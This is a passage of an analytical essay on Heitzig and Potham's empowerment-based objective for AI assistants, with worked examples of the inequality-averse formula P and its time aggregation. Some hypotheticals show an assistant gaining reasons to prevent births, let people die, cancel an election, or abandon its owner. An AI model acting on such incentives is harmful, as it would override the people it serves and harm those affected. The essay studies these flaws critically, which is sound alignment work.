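Even an assistant that counts everyone may sacrifice somebody if it adds up everyone's empowerment. Suppose it can give the user 1 bit and leave the bystander with 2, or give the user 5 bits and leave the bystander with none. The second choice has the higher total, 5 bits rather than 3, although it takes away everything the bystander could do.

Heitzig and Potham propose a different way to combine people's power:

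P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here I is each person's individual power, based on the goals she could attain, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much extra weight the least powerful people get. Someone who can choose among k certain outcomes adds 1/k^ξ to the sum. This works like a penalty. It is 1 for a person with no choice, and it approaches zero as her options increase. With ξ = 1, the two choices look like this:

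| Situation | User | Bystander | Plain sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant acts | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 | −0.32 |
| It helps the user a little | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 | 0.42 |
| It helps the user a lot and traps the bystander | 5 bits | 0 bits | 5 | −0.04 |

A plain sum favours trapping the bystander, while P favours leaving him alone.

Small losses are easier to offset. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham work out some exchange rates for ξ = 1 when people have many options. If one person loses an option, the assistant can offset the loss by giving two more options to someone who had the same number, or five more to someone who had twice as many.

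They also prove that some losses can't be offset by any gain to others. Suppose eight people have 1 bit each and ξ is 3. Each person's penalty is 2⁻³, or 1/8, so the penalties add up to 1 and P is 0. If the assistant takes away one person's only choice, her penalty becomes 1. The other seven still have penalties above zero, however many bits they gain, so the total exceeds 1 and P falls below 0. Under a plain sum, the exchange would count as an improvement as soon as the seven gained more than 1 bit between them.

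In general, if one person loses their last bit, gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each can't make up for it when k is at most 2^ξ − 1.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, as they did for individual power. Under two of these, it doesn't matter who has which amount of power, and each person contributes independently. Under another, adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves P unchanged. This rules out a plain sum, because such a person would make it infinite, and it limits how much anyone's gains can count. They call this axiom "disempowerment focus" because their main worry is people losing power. The axiom reflects that worry, so an assistant couldn't discover it by studying the world.

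The formula doesn't always favour equal shares. If an assistant divides money between two people and each person's bits rise in proportion to her money, the best split is equal. But suppose two people on different islands both need the same boat. It would give either of them 3 bits, but half a boat is useless. Splitting it would leave both with nothing and P at −1. The assistant would instead give the boat to one of them, which raises P to −0.17.

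### Power over time and under uncertainty

P describes a single moment. To compare futures, Heitzig and Potham combine the values of P over time and then over everything that might happen:

L = −log₂ of the expected value of (Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ

The sum covers all later moments, and γ sets how much they count. The exponent η (eta) sets how strongly the assistant prefers power to be steady, and ρ (rho) sets how strongly it avoids gambles with people's power. L is the long-term power that the assistant softly maximizes.

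For example, suppose η and ρ are both 1 and there is no discounting. If P is 2 at each of two moments, L is 1. If P is 0 at one moment and 4 at the other, L is −0.09, although the average P is the same. With a single moment, L is 2 if P is certain to be 2, but 0.91 if P is equally likely to be 0 or 4.

Each moment adds a penalty, so a future that ends early can score better than one that continues. For example, with γ = 0.99 and the other parameters at 1, the penalties for one person with a steady 2 bits add up to 25, which gives an L of −4.64. If a disaster takes away all her power and the model stops there, the total is only 1 and L is 0, a better score. If the model continues with her at 0 bits forever, the total is 100 and L is −6.64. Designers therefore have to represent death as a lasting loss of power, not as the end of the calculation.

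It also matters whether power is combined across people first or over time first. Suppose two people take turns having 4 bits while the other has none, or one always has 4 and the other always has none. These score equally under the formula above, because at every moment one person has 4 bits and the other has none. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first combines each person's power over their whole life, then combines the results across people. With ξ = 2 and η = 1, taking turns scores higher under this alternative. They chose to combine across people first mostly for practical reasons, including that it gives a measure of everyone's power at a given moment and makes learning easier.

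### Which numbers are moral choices

Some of what the assistant needs is factual, such as what its actions would cause and how people would behave if they had a certain goal. Its designers can check at least part of this against what happens. They can't check these numbers, which Heitzig and Potham call normative:

| Parameter | What a higher value does |
|---|---|
| Person's discount factor γ | Gives more weight to goals that take a long time to reach |
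| ζ | Gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably |
| ξ | Protects the least powerful people more |
| Assistant's discount factor γ | Gives more weight to power in the distant future |
| η | Favours steady power over time |
| ρ | Favours certainty over gambles |

Even ordinary-looking settings have moral consequences. A designer might set the assistant's discount factor γ to 0.99 per year only because it makes training easier, but the power people have 70 years from now would then count about half as much as the power they have today.

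Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, ξ to 1, η to 1.1 and both discount factors to 0.99 in their key-and-door experiment. The experiment has only one simulated person, so it doesn't show how an assistant with this objective would treat people whose interests conflict. *When Empowerment Disempowers* includes several people but uses a plain sum instead of P. The case for P therefore rests on its axioms and on invented examples.

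### Who is on the list

Before calculating P, the assistant needs a list of the people whose power counts. Suppose two people have 3 bits each and ξ is 1, so P is 2. They then have a child who grows up to have 3 bits as well. If the child joins the list at birth, P is 1.42 once she has grown up, because a third person adds a third penalty. The assistant would therefore have a reason to prevent the birth. If she was on the list before birth, with 0 bits, P rises from −0.32 to 1.42 by the time she has grown up, so the assistant would have a reason to encourage the birth.

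Death raises the same problem. If one of the three dies and stays on the list with 0 bits, P falls from 1.42 to −0.32. If the assistant removes her from the list, P rises to 2, so the assistant would have a reason to let people die. A fixed list of everyone now alive avoids this but excludes future generations. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions of population ethics and of who counts as human are likely to arise, as they do in theories of welfare. The assistant's behaviour depends on the answers to these questions, which the formula doesn't supply.

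The formula also gives no priority to the person who owns the assistant. A household robot that used it would have a reason to leave its owner and help the least powerful person it could reach. That might be admirable, but few people would buy such a robot. It may be more realistic for an assistant to serve one person within limits that protect everyone else, as Heitzig and Potham also suggest.

### Groups and power over others

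P includes only the power of individuals, but people can do many things only together. Suppose 1,001 people vote for one of two parties, and each voter treats the others as equally likely to vote either way. She gets the result she wants about 51.3% of the time. With ζ = 2, her power is log₂(2 × 0.513²), or −0.93 bits. If an assistant cancelled the election and always put the same party in power, she would be certain of one result and unable to get the other, so her power would be 0 bits. Every voter's power would go up, and so would P.

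The voters as a group, though, have lost the 1 bit of power they had when together they could choose either party. Heitzig and Potham mention that designers could calculate the power of groups to attain collective goals and include it in P. That would give the assistant a reason to protect the election. But 30 people can form more than a billion groups, and some of those groups would use their power against everyone else, so designers would have to decide which groups count and how much.

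Power over other people is also difficult to account for. Suppose a guard can lock a man in a room or leave the door open, and the man can do any of eight things if it is open. If the assistant treats the guard's two choices as equally likely, the man can do what he wants half the time and has 1 bit of power. If it predicts that the guard will always leave the door open, the man has 3 bits, even though the guard can still lock him in.

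Heitzig and Potham say they didn't study people's ability to affect one another's power, but they expect their assistant's aversion to inequality to make it reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others. That reluctance would depend on its predictions. If the assistant were confident that the guard was kind, it would have little reason to withhold the key from him.

### Is such a strong aversion to inequality defensible?

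Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme, but defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights, which the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura discussed in 1996. On this view, each person has a right to some small area of choice, and benefits to others can't justify taking it away. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 because this protects a person's "last binary choice" from being traded for any gain to one other person who has at least 1 bit.

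This kind of formula also has the practical advantage of limiting the effect of large scores, which are often the least trustworthy. The program that recorded a woman's typing, for example, gave her 997 bits. In a plain sum, those bits would outweigh taking the last bit from each of 900 people. With P, they could only reduce her own penalty, which is already small if she has a normal range of options.

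But the protection depends on how many other people there are, so the formula doesn't give anyone a right in the usual sense. At ξ = 3, the protection holds against gains to seven others. With eight others, the assistant may take one person's last choice if each of the others ends up with more than 2 bits. With a million others, a gain of about three millionths of a bit each would be enough. Protecting one person against small gains to eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33.

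Raising ξ also has drawbacks, and some appear even at 3. Suppose one person has 1 bit of power and seven others have 5 bits each, or 32 options. Under the formula, an assistant could cut each of the others from 32 options to 7 if this gave the first person another tenth of a bit, raising her power from the equivalent of 2 options to 2.14. Many people who want to help the worst off would think this takes too much from the others.

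The guarantee also only prevents the assistant from taking someone's last bit to give other people more than they already have. If two people are about to lose their last bit and the assistant can save them by taking a third person's, P favours doing so. That may be the right choice in some emergencies, but many people think a right should prevent exactly this. P also protects a last bit whatever it consists of, even if it is only a choice between two drinks.

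Giving extra weight to people with little power seems reasonable, especially when an assistant's estimates of large gains are unreliable. How much weight to give is much less clear, and no value of ξ firmly protects one person while making only moderate demands on everyone else. Designers who want to protect certain choices, however many people would benefit from their removal, would have to name those choices and forbid the assistant to take them away.
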